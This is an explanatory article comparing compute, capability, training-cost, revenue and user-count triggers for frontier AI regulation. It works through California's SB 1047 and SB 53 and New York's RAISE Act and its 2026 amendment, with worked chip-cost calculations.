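# Training cost, revenue and user numbers as triggers for AI regulation

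## What a regulatory trigger does, and the four quantities compared here

A regulatory trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty apply to a developer, a model or a service. Many ordinary laws have one. In the United States, a business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Both examples come from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested in September 2024. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

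The choice of trigger is still unusually unsettled in AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. It found broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce them, but the nine differ on which developers and models to cover.

Ideally a law would cover developers in proportion to the risk they create, but nobody can measure that risk directly. A laboratory can test whether a toy exceeds the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million, but no comparable test gives the probability that a language model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Legislators therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that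 the computing power put into a model is a proxy for its capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, and that rules built on nested proxies easily drift from their purpose.

### Compute thresholds and capability triggers

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on advanced AI, define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of that. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and an operation counts the same at every company.

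The main complaint about training compute as a trigger is that it misses gains from other methods. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99% of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since improved models with much less additional training compute. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to work on each answer, scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o had scored 48%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Another method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with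 3% of the compute, and most rules count only the compute used to train the student. Models also use compute after training, when they answer questions, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found no compute-threshold regime that attaches a duty to it.

Ordinary efficiency gains also weaken a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years; at the fast end, in about seven months. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year already took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own can miss strong models, and that Anthropic had proposed 10²⁵ for large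 developers since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* ranks compute thresholds among the best options available for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them alongside other metrics to decide which models to examine. Compute may be good enough for this limited purpose if someone keeps updating the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that isn't updated covers a growing number of models that have fallen behind the frontier, and it also misses efficient models that have reached the frontier with less compute.

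A capability trigger is based on what a model can demonstrably do. For example, part of the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since rescinded) covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to design chemical or biological weapons. Such a trigger measures capability directly instead of inferring it from compute, so improvements in efficiency do not make it obsolete. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, prefers capability-based definitions for a different reason, which is that more and more models will cross any fixed compute threshold, with a projected 239 above 10²⁶ operations by 2030. But capabilities are much harder to measure than operations, and they can be measured only once the model exists, which is late for any rule about how to train it.

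The more awkward complaint is that if a dangerous test result brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look very hard for one. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that measured capability changed when AI agents were allowed to use more computing during a test. A company could therefore run a short test with little computing and truthfully report a low score. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related worry about any trigger that companies apply to themselves. They cite an earlier New York AI rule under which firms decided whether they were in scope, and very few found that they were. The complaint loses much of its force if outsiders run the tests, since they can reproduce a capability result more easily than they can reconstruct a training run, but much then depends on who the testers are and what access they have.

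### Four measures of size

Some legislators have turned instead to figures that companies already keep, and four of these recur in laws and proposals. A training-cost floor excludes models that cost less than a set dollar amount to train. A revenue test measures a company's gross revenue over a stated period, and a spending test measures its spending on AI research and development. A user-count test counts the people or businesses that use a service. All four give a number, which has some value in itself. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticize compute thresholds but still prefer a bright line to a qualitative test with several parts, which they think would leave companies too uncertain and discourage innovation.

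The four quantities apply to different things and become known at different times. The table compares them with compute and capability. Its last column gives the closest category in the taxonomy of Bommasani and colleagues, which sorts thresholds by whether they are based on properties of the developer, the cost of making a model, the model itself or its impact on the world.

| Quantity | Attaches to | When it can be known | Category |
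|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Model | Estimated before training | Cost |
| Measured capability | Model | After training | Model |
| Training cost | Model | Estimated before training | Cost |
| Revenue | Company | After the financial year | Developer |
| AI research spending | Company | Budgeted ahead, final after the financial year | Developer |
| Number of users | Service, sometimes model | After release | Impact |

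The duties a law can usefully impose depend on when the developer learns that they apply. A duty to handle training data carefully is of little use if it is triggered by user numbers, because the developer learns that it applies only after release. Revenue is usually known earlier, since last year's accounts are usually ready before next year's model is. But a revenue trigger would miss a new company that trains a powerful model before it has sold anything.

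Triggers also differ in whether they apply to a model or a company. A cost floor has to be applied to each model separately, so someone must decide where one model ends and the next begins. Company figures don't require that decision. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly because regulators would not have to define every kind of compute, and a 2025 Carnegie proposal would use research spending to determine which organisations to regulate. Company figures can be less precise, however, since a company's total revenue may have little to do with AI.

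Bommasani and colleagues considered generic developer-level thresholds, such as headcount or revenue, undesirable for AI because they are imprecise. Small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while the thresholds might cover huge firms in other industries that were only trying AI out. They advised against using training compute or any other cost-level measure alone, and suggested that legislators who used compute at all should use it as an inexpensive initial filter. They considered training cost in dollars a worse measure than compute because it is hard to calibrate across developers. They found risk evaluations and observed impact promising for safety policy, but not yet ready to use. There was no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, may not know how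 many people use it.

They generally advised choosing a measure that matches the aim of the policy and letting officials later change both the metric and the threshold value. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a $500 million revenue test, about three months after their report came out. The law pairs that test with a compute threshold so that it doesn't cover large firms that are only experimenting. Whether to cover a small developer of a powerful model is a harder question, and the answer depends on the purpose of the size test.

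### Tracking risk and tracking ability to pay

A size test can track risk only if expected harm grows with size. This is often plausible for user numbers, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice will probably hurt more people if it has 100 million users than if it has 10,000. It is much less plausible for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws mostly address, because misuse of a single copy of a capable model might be enough to cause one, and the developer's revenue in the previous year doesn't directly affect that risk. Training cost and research spending fall somewhere in between. Both have some connection with capability because large budgets pay for large training runs, but methods that save compute also save money, so a capable model could fall below a spending threshold just as it could fall below a compute threshold.

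A size test can also track ability to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a compliance programme (staff, testing, documents, lawyers) costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1% for one that earns $500 million and 0.03% for one that earns $17 billion. A rule that hardly affects the largest company could therefore put a start-up out of business. Formal economic models of exemptions also rely on a fixed compliance cost. If compliance cost 1% of revenue at every size, this argument for exempting small companies would not apply.

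Arguments about AI thresholds often switch between the two purposes. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His objection is about money and doesn't address how dangerous the smaller developers' models are, so adding a revenue test would largely answer it. SB 53 has both purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law's thresholds as designed to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks, while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

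For many companies the two aims give the same answer. The table shows where they part.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | A leading laboratory with billions in revenue. Both purposes support covering it. | A small developer with a powerful model, as in the DeepSeek example. Risk is a reason to cover it; cost is a reason to exempt it. |
| **Harmless models** | An established firm in another industry that is trying out AI. It can afford to comply, but little safety comes of it. | A start-up with a modest chatbot. Both purposes support leaving it alone. |

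Lawyers call the error in the bottom left cell over-inclusion, which means covering those who pose little risk. It wastes money, though the company can bear the expense. Exempting the developer in the top right cell is under-inclusion, which means failing to cover those who pose a lot of risk, and it is the more serious mistake in a law about catastrophes. Legislators can reduce the conflict by imposing cheap duties, such as reporting a serious accident, on every frontier developer and exempting small companies only from the expensive ones, but this does not help if the expensive duties are the ones that prevent the accident.

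### Joint and either-or tests

Most laws combine several conditions, and how they combine them can matter as much as the numbers. Under a joint test, the duty applies only if a developer meets every condition, while under an either-or test meeting one is enough. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, changed from an either-or test to a joint test as it moved through the legislature. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. In the final version, a newly trained model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* explains that the earlier wording guarded against covering too few models as training became more efficient, and the later wording guarded against covering too many as computing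 became cheaper.

Suppose a regulation sets one threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and another at $500 million in revenue. One company has $2 billion in revenue and trains an efficient, highly capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has $20 million in revenue. If the regulation applies only to companies that exceed both thresholds, it covers neither company. If exceeding either threshold is enough, it covers both, along with every supermarket chain and insurer that has more than $500 million in revenue and has trained any model. Requiring both also makes the regulation easier to avoid, since a developer needs to stay below only one threshold.

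Three questions therefore apply to any trigger based on money or users. The first is what it measures, including whose revenue counts, over which period, and whose estimate of the cost is used. The second is how a developer can stay under the threshold without becoming less dangerous. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn imagine companies that stop training just short of a compute threshold, and a company can similarly time its revenue or divide up its spending. The third is whether the threshold separates dangerous developers from harmless ones or only sorts developers by whether they can afford to comply.

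## California's SB 1047 and the $100 million training-cost floor

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made developers test their most expensive AI models for catastrophic dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and both houses passed it in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it the most prominent American proposal for regulating AI based on the properties of individual models.

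Whether a model was covered mattered a great deal because the bill's requirements were heavy. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

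### The definition of a covered model

The final text of the bill, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a newly trained model if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

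A company that owned its chips, or had negotiated a large discount, still had to work out what the same computing would have cost at average cloud prices, so its actual spending was irrelevant. The bill used prices at the start of training, which made sense because several duties applied before training began and the developer had to know by then whether it was covered. But the developer made the estimate itself, and the bill did not specify a chip or price index.

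The maximum fine for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety depended on a similar market price. It was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A low price estimate could therefore exempt a model from the law or, if the model was still covered, reduce the maximum fine.

SB 1047 set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on more data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the work took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less had no obligations. The $10 million figure was a late addition, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents it as protection for people who build on open models.

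From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change both compute figures by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar figures would rise each year with Californian consumer prices, and otherwise only the legislature could change them. The agency could therefore narrow the law as far as it liked by raising the compute threshold, but lowering the threshold could extend the law only to models that met the dollar floor.

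### Why Wiener added the floor

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 had no dollar figure. Wiener announced one at a town hall, where he said he was "not looking to cover startups" or people who make smaller models, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. The floor was in the text by 5 June. In a statement quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he described the bill's targets as "well-resourced developers" and promised that startups would have no new burdens. His argument is about ability to pay, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan link the amendment to the expected fall in the price of computing.

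Supporters used the floor to answer the charge that the bill would crush small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only above $100 million and no official could lower that figure. The main trade associations (TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce) still opposed the bill when the committee met on 18 June.

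Some supporters of the bill disliked the change. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new bill would grow weaker over time, since $100 million would buy more computing each year and the same amount of computing would produce a more capable model. He argued that the earlier bill would have grown stricter, because it also covered models at the 2024 performance level, which more developers would reach as training became more efficient. He did see a political advantage in the change, since a developer that spends $100 million on one training run can't easily claim to be small.

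The Assembly committee also noted that the legislature might have to amend the law if 10²⁶ operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved able to cause critical harm.

### From operations to dollars

The price of a training run depends on how many chips it occupies and for how long:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when the legislature debated SB 1047, peaks at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, meaning it reaches 40% of that peak in practice, it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

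At that price the dollar floor has no effect, because every run above 10²⁶ operations costs more than $100 million. Below about $1.42 an hour, a run can pass the compute threshold but cost less than $100 million, so the bill would not cover it.

Chip rental prices have changed enough to greatly affect the cost of a training run. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows the average rental price of an H100 across providers falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The same training run would have cost about $465 million at the first price and $197 million at the second. Long contracts were cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, which would bring the run to $119 million, not far above the floor. Demand then exceeded supply, and the contract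 price rose to $2.35 by March 2026, or $165 million for the run. A dollar floor can thus cover more models during a chip shortage, even if the models themselves are the same.

Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic reduce the cost much further. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and both it and the H100 run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely. SB 1047 counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The table gives the cost of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. For the H100, it uses a mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, from an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, it uses SemiAnalysis's April 2026 average of $3.68 an hour.

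| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours (millions) | Price at which the tests change places | Cost at 2026 prices | Test that decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 | $1.42 | $192 million | Compute |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 | $2.85 | $96 million | Dollars |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 | $3.24 | $114 million | Compute |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 | $6.48 | $57 million | Dollars |

So for a developer that trains on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic, the dollar floor determines whether a model is covered, and the effective compute threshold is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak in 8-bit arithmetic, but even at 30% utilisation the run costs only $76 million, still below the floor. The 16-bit run is above the floor, but a 12% fall in the rental price would take it below. Prices may already be falling, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold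 Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late November 2026.

The bill left much to the developer's judgement, as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic shows. In the same week of October, the median H100 price was $3.53 in advertisements and $2.74 in actual transactions. The run costs $124 million at the advertised price, above the $100 million floor, and $96 million at the transaction price, below it. Both are "market prices", and a developer could reasonably defend using either.

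Mowshowitz had expected the cost of 10²⁶ operations to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024. He relied on a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million with older A100 chips. The formula also gives $70 million for an H100 at $2 an hour if the run uses 8-bit arithmetic. The prediction was premature for 16-bit arithmetic, which would have cost at least $133 million at the one-year H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis reports for the last quarter of 2024 ($1.90 to $2.10 an hour).

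The $100 million floor would also have left the agency little room to lower the compute threshold. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs less than $6 million on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic, so lowering the threshold to that level would have had no effect. The agency would have had more room with fine-tuning, where the floor was $10 million. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $42 million, so it could have cut that compute threshold by about three-quarters before reaching the cost floor.

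Cost also looks weakest as a sign of danger when a model is fine-tuned. The Assembly committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee treated with some caution. A change that costs almost nothing could therefore make a safe model unsafe. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, but the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

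### What the price of a final run leaves out

SB 1047's $100 million floor counted only the cost of computing, calculated by multiplying the amount used to train a model by a price. It excluded salaries, data licences and payments to the people who write or grade training examples. The floor therefore could not catch a developer who spent heavily on expert-written data and little on computing, although a test of total training cost would.

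Even for computing alone, Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legislature would have to settle about what counts as a training cost. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and the law would have to say whether the repeated work counts. It would also have to say whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by another model), or to try an experimental technique on the model that proves useless. If models learn continuously after release, all their everyday use might count as training. These questions matter more for a law that applies to single models than for one that adds up a developer's spending across its models, as an early version of New York's RAISE Act did.

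DeepSeek's published costs show how much a reported training cost depends on such choices. The company reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had cost less than $6 million. It multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2, much as SB 1047 would have required, and stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the total also left out the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. They conclude that the real cost was much greater and that other developers could use the same narrow accounting to stay below a legal threshold.

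Their conclusion is probably right, but the teacher model may not be the main reason. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, and reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this further training had cost $294,000. If the version used to train V3 cost about the same, including it would raise V3's total by only 5%. The research and experiments that DeepSeek openly excluded were probably a much larger expense, since most developers spend only part of their research budget on final training runs. R1's cost depends even more on what is counted, since it could accurately be given as $294,000 or, with the base model included, about $6 million.

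None of this would have changed the result under SB 1047. V3's total would have needed to be about 18 times higher to reach $100 million. Even then, the bill would not have covered V3, because it also set a compute threshold, and 2.8 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation amount to only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The boundary matters more for a law with a lower cost floor, or one where cost alone can bring a model under the law.

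### Rules for counting

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for such laws. The most important is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions, purchased data and teacher models. They were partly replying to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose guidelines would count only the training run that leads to the final model and leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches. Under those guidelines, a developer could train ten versions, release the best one and report a tenth of the work.

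Two of the principles are exemptions. The first lets developers leave out the cost of open models and datasets they get free from others, because that cost is often impossible to trace and anybody else could use them too. This creates a loophole, since a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and start the count from zero. Casper and colleagues would therefore let regulators count anything the same developer had released within, for example, the previous six months. They also treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that partners can't split the work between them. The second exemption covers work done only to reduce risk, such as removing child abuse images from training data. Without it, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to skip safety work. But developers can describe ordinary improvements as safety measures, so each claim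 would need a written justification that an auditor could check.

The table compares their proposal with SB 1047's $100 million figure.

| Expense | SB 1047 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Included | Included |
| Restarted runs and discarded versions | Unclear | Included |
| Synthetic data and teacher models | Unclear | Included |
| Data bought from people | Excluded | Included |
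| Other developers' open models | Separate rule for fine-tuning covered models | Excluded |
| Training done only to reduce risk | Included | Excluded if justified |
| Salaries and purchase of hardware | Excluded | Excluded |

Three further principles deal with administration. Developers could use reasonable estimates when they don't have exact figures, for instance when they pay to query another company's model and can't see how much computing it used. They would have to file an itemised report explaining each estimate and exemption. Officials would revise the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

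The remaining principle conflicts directly with SB 1047, which required a model to meet both a cost and a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues want either one to be enough, because developers can substitute one for the other. Machine-generated data takes a lot of computing but little money, while human-written data takes a lot of money but no computing. An either-or test would have done little to address this in SB 1047, however, because the bill calculated cost by multiplying compute by a price. The two tests could give different results when prices or chips changed, but the cost test could not detect spending on anything other than computing.

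The narrow definition has the practical advantage that an outsider can check it. Anyone who knows the number of operations, the chip and the rental price can quickly estimate the cost. Mowshowitz approved of the bill's switch to market prices for calculating fines because it stopped developers from understating their own costs. A full count is fairer and harder to game by choosing which costs to include, but it depends on the developer's internal records. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that auditing training practices in such detail would burden companies and take up regulators' staff time without making anybody safer. Casper and colleagues accept that grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later helps several models.

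### The veto and the reply to it

In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that the bill should have regulated models by the risk of their use rather than by their size, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. In his view, it would miss small models used in high-risk settings and impose strict rules on large models doing harmless work. A Colorado bill had taken the approach he seemed to prefer. While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that Colorado's bill applied according to the business sector or application, whereas California's applied according to the complexity of the model.

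Part of this argument concerns harms that SB 1047 did not cover. A small model that screens job applicants may discriminate against thousands of people, but it is unlikely to cause mass casualties, and a different law can deal with it. A more direct objection to the floor is that models that are cheap to train can also be catastrophically dangerous.

The reply is that new dangers should appear first in the most expensive models. If larger training runs produce new abilities, the first model able to help with a biological weapon will cost well over $100 million to train, and the law will have required its developer to test for that ability before release. By the time a cheaper model catches up, governments and other developers will know about the danger. Mowshowitz made roughly this argument when he conceded that the floor might not matter much in practice. He added that a developer behind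 the frontier could have claimed an exemption anyway by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed that exemption later in June, and after that only the cost and compute thresholds exempted weaker models.

The reply supports the floor as a way to discover dangers, but much less as a way to prevent them. If a $300 million model is found to help make a weapon, a $60 million model with the same ability is just as dangerous, but its developer would have had no duties under SB 1047. The premise that expensive models come first has also weakened. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

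That example is not decisive, because OpenAI released o1 itself at the same time and could have found any new danger in that model. The Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are a stronger counterexample. Under SB 1047's original figures, Anthropic would have had no duty to test them, no matter how much it had spent on the research behind them.

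## New York's RAISE Act and its change from spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, its own bill with a $100 million cost floor, in June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten version selects developers by their revenue instead of their spending on computing.

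### Who the 2025 Act covered

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put all its duties on "large developers". They had to publish a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

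The Act defined a frontier model as either of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- a model distilled from a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

A large developer was anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

The spending total mattered only to a company that made nothing but distilled models, which would have needed about twenty of them at just over $5 million each to reach it. A single model of the first kind already cost more than $100 million, so its developer met the second condition automatically. Money spent on models that met neither definition did not count, so a developer could have trained five models from scratch at $80 million each, spent $400 million and had no duties.

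The definition of compute cost closely resembled the one in SB 1047, with two differences. New York specified average "published" prices for cloud computing, which seems to favour advertised prices over the lower prices customers actually pay, although some firms publish indexes of those lower prices too. New York also counted only the computing used in the "final training run", whereas an earlier print of the bill, New York State Senate S 6953-A, had counted the computing used in training generally. The change favoured developers by excluding failed runs and discarded versions. As in California, the developer made the estimate.

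Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. Bores explained in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that universities don't have the same incentive to skip a safety plan as companies in a commercial race. If a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model to a buyer, the buyer became the large developer under the Act and took on the duties.

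Bores estimated that the bill would apply to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. The Chamber of Progress called it an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He was very nearly right, because the bill imposed no duties on start-ups without a frontier model, and few start-ups can spend $100 million on computing.

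### Why distilled models needed their own rule

To distil a model, a developer typically sends many prompts to a large "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a smaller "student" model to give similar ones. The student's developer doesn't have to pay for the teacher's original training.

Distillation is a problem for any law based on training cost. If a teacher model cost $200 million and its student cost $8 million, only the $8 million counts for the student, however similar the two models are. Lowering the general floor to $5 million would not cover the student, because the student would still fall below the compute threshold. Removing that threshold as well would cover the student, but also every other model that cost more than $5 million. New York therefore kept the high floor for most models and set a lower one, with no compute threshold, for students of frontier models.

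Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked Bores what would be lost without this rule. Bores answered that the bill would not cover anything like DeepSeek, which he said had largely prompted the rule. He accepted that the bill would not cover DeepSeek's V3 itself, because he believed V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which had not taken 10²⁶ operations to train. But he said the bill would cover a future version if it was available in New York.

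The distillation rule was a response to DeepSeek's cheap and very capable model, but the $100 million total makes it doubtful that the rule would have covered the company. V3's reported training cost of just under $6 million was above the $5 million floor. However, DeepSeek would have had to distil about 18 models at that cost to become a large developer, unless it also trained a model above the main floor.

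The distillation provision had other gaps. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, which exempted students of students and students of any teacher trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable that teacher was. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it was debatable whether a student somewhat weaker than its teacher was covered.

Enforcement would also have been difficult. Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so the developer of a student model might not know whether the teacher model qualified. A company that copies a rival's model without permission is also unlikely to report it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through distillation, as PBS reported.

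The rule would probably have mattered most for the leading laboratories' own smaller models. Once a company was a large developer, each of its distilled models that cost more than $5 million needed the same precautions before release as the teacher model. Mowshowitz used OpenAI's o3-pro model to estimate how many distilled models had passed that figure by June 2025. The estimate was probably none, with later growth coming mostly from companies that also trained $100 million models. These are only a chatbot's estimates, but it is plausible that those companies would account for most of the growth, since they own the best teacher models and have the most money.

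### The 2026 amendment

The amendment, which the New York State Senate published as S 8828, replaced the act's whole text with one based on California's SB 53. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its training cost. The count includes later fine-tuning, but the amended act has no rule for distilled models. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

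The new Act has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short report about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and help pay for a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act no longer includes the earlier version's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

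The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a serious accident breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine for doing so. The revenue test therefore determines which developers can be fined, as well as which have the heavier duties.

The table applies both versions to five invented developers.

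| Developer | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million in revenue; one model above 10²⁶ operations that cost $120 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
| $600 million in revenue; one model above 10²⁶ operations that cost $80 million | No duties | All duties |
| $50 million in revenue; one model above 10²⁶ operations that cost $80 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $50 million in revenue; 20 models distilled from frontier models at $6 million each | All duties | No duties |
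| $2 billion in revenue; one undistilled model at 5 × 10²⁵ operations that cost $40 million | No duties | No duties |

The first developer resembles a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives a possible example, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue but was thought to be doing large training runs. The second developer, which paid less for the computing to train an equally large model, is realistic because newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic have brought the price of 10²⁶ operations well below $100 million.

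Two smaller changes also affect who is covered. The university exemption now applies only to institutions in New York State and to Empire AI, a research computing consortium there. The definition of a frontier developer no longer includes the rule about sales. It now describes someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company that buys a finished model doesn't obviously qualify.

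The original Act, which contained the spending test, was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Eight days after that date, she signed the amendment that replaced the spending test with a revenue test. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the new starting date.

Some legal summaries give outdated or mixed versions of the act's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the $100 million spending test, which was still in the signed text. The National Law Review combines the new revenue test with the old cost floor and distillation rule, which matches neither version. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment correctly but gives the old definition of a large developer in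 the wording of the earlier print.

### Why New York changed the test

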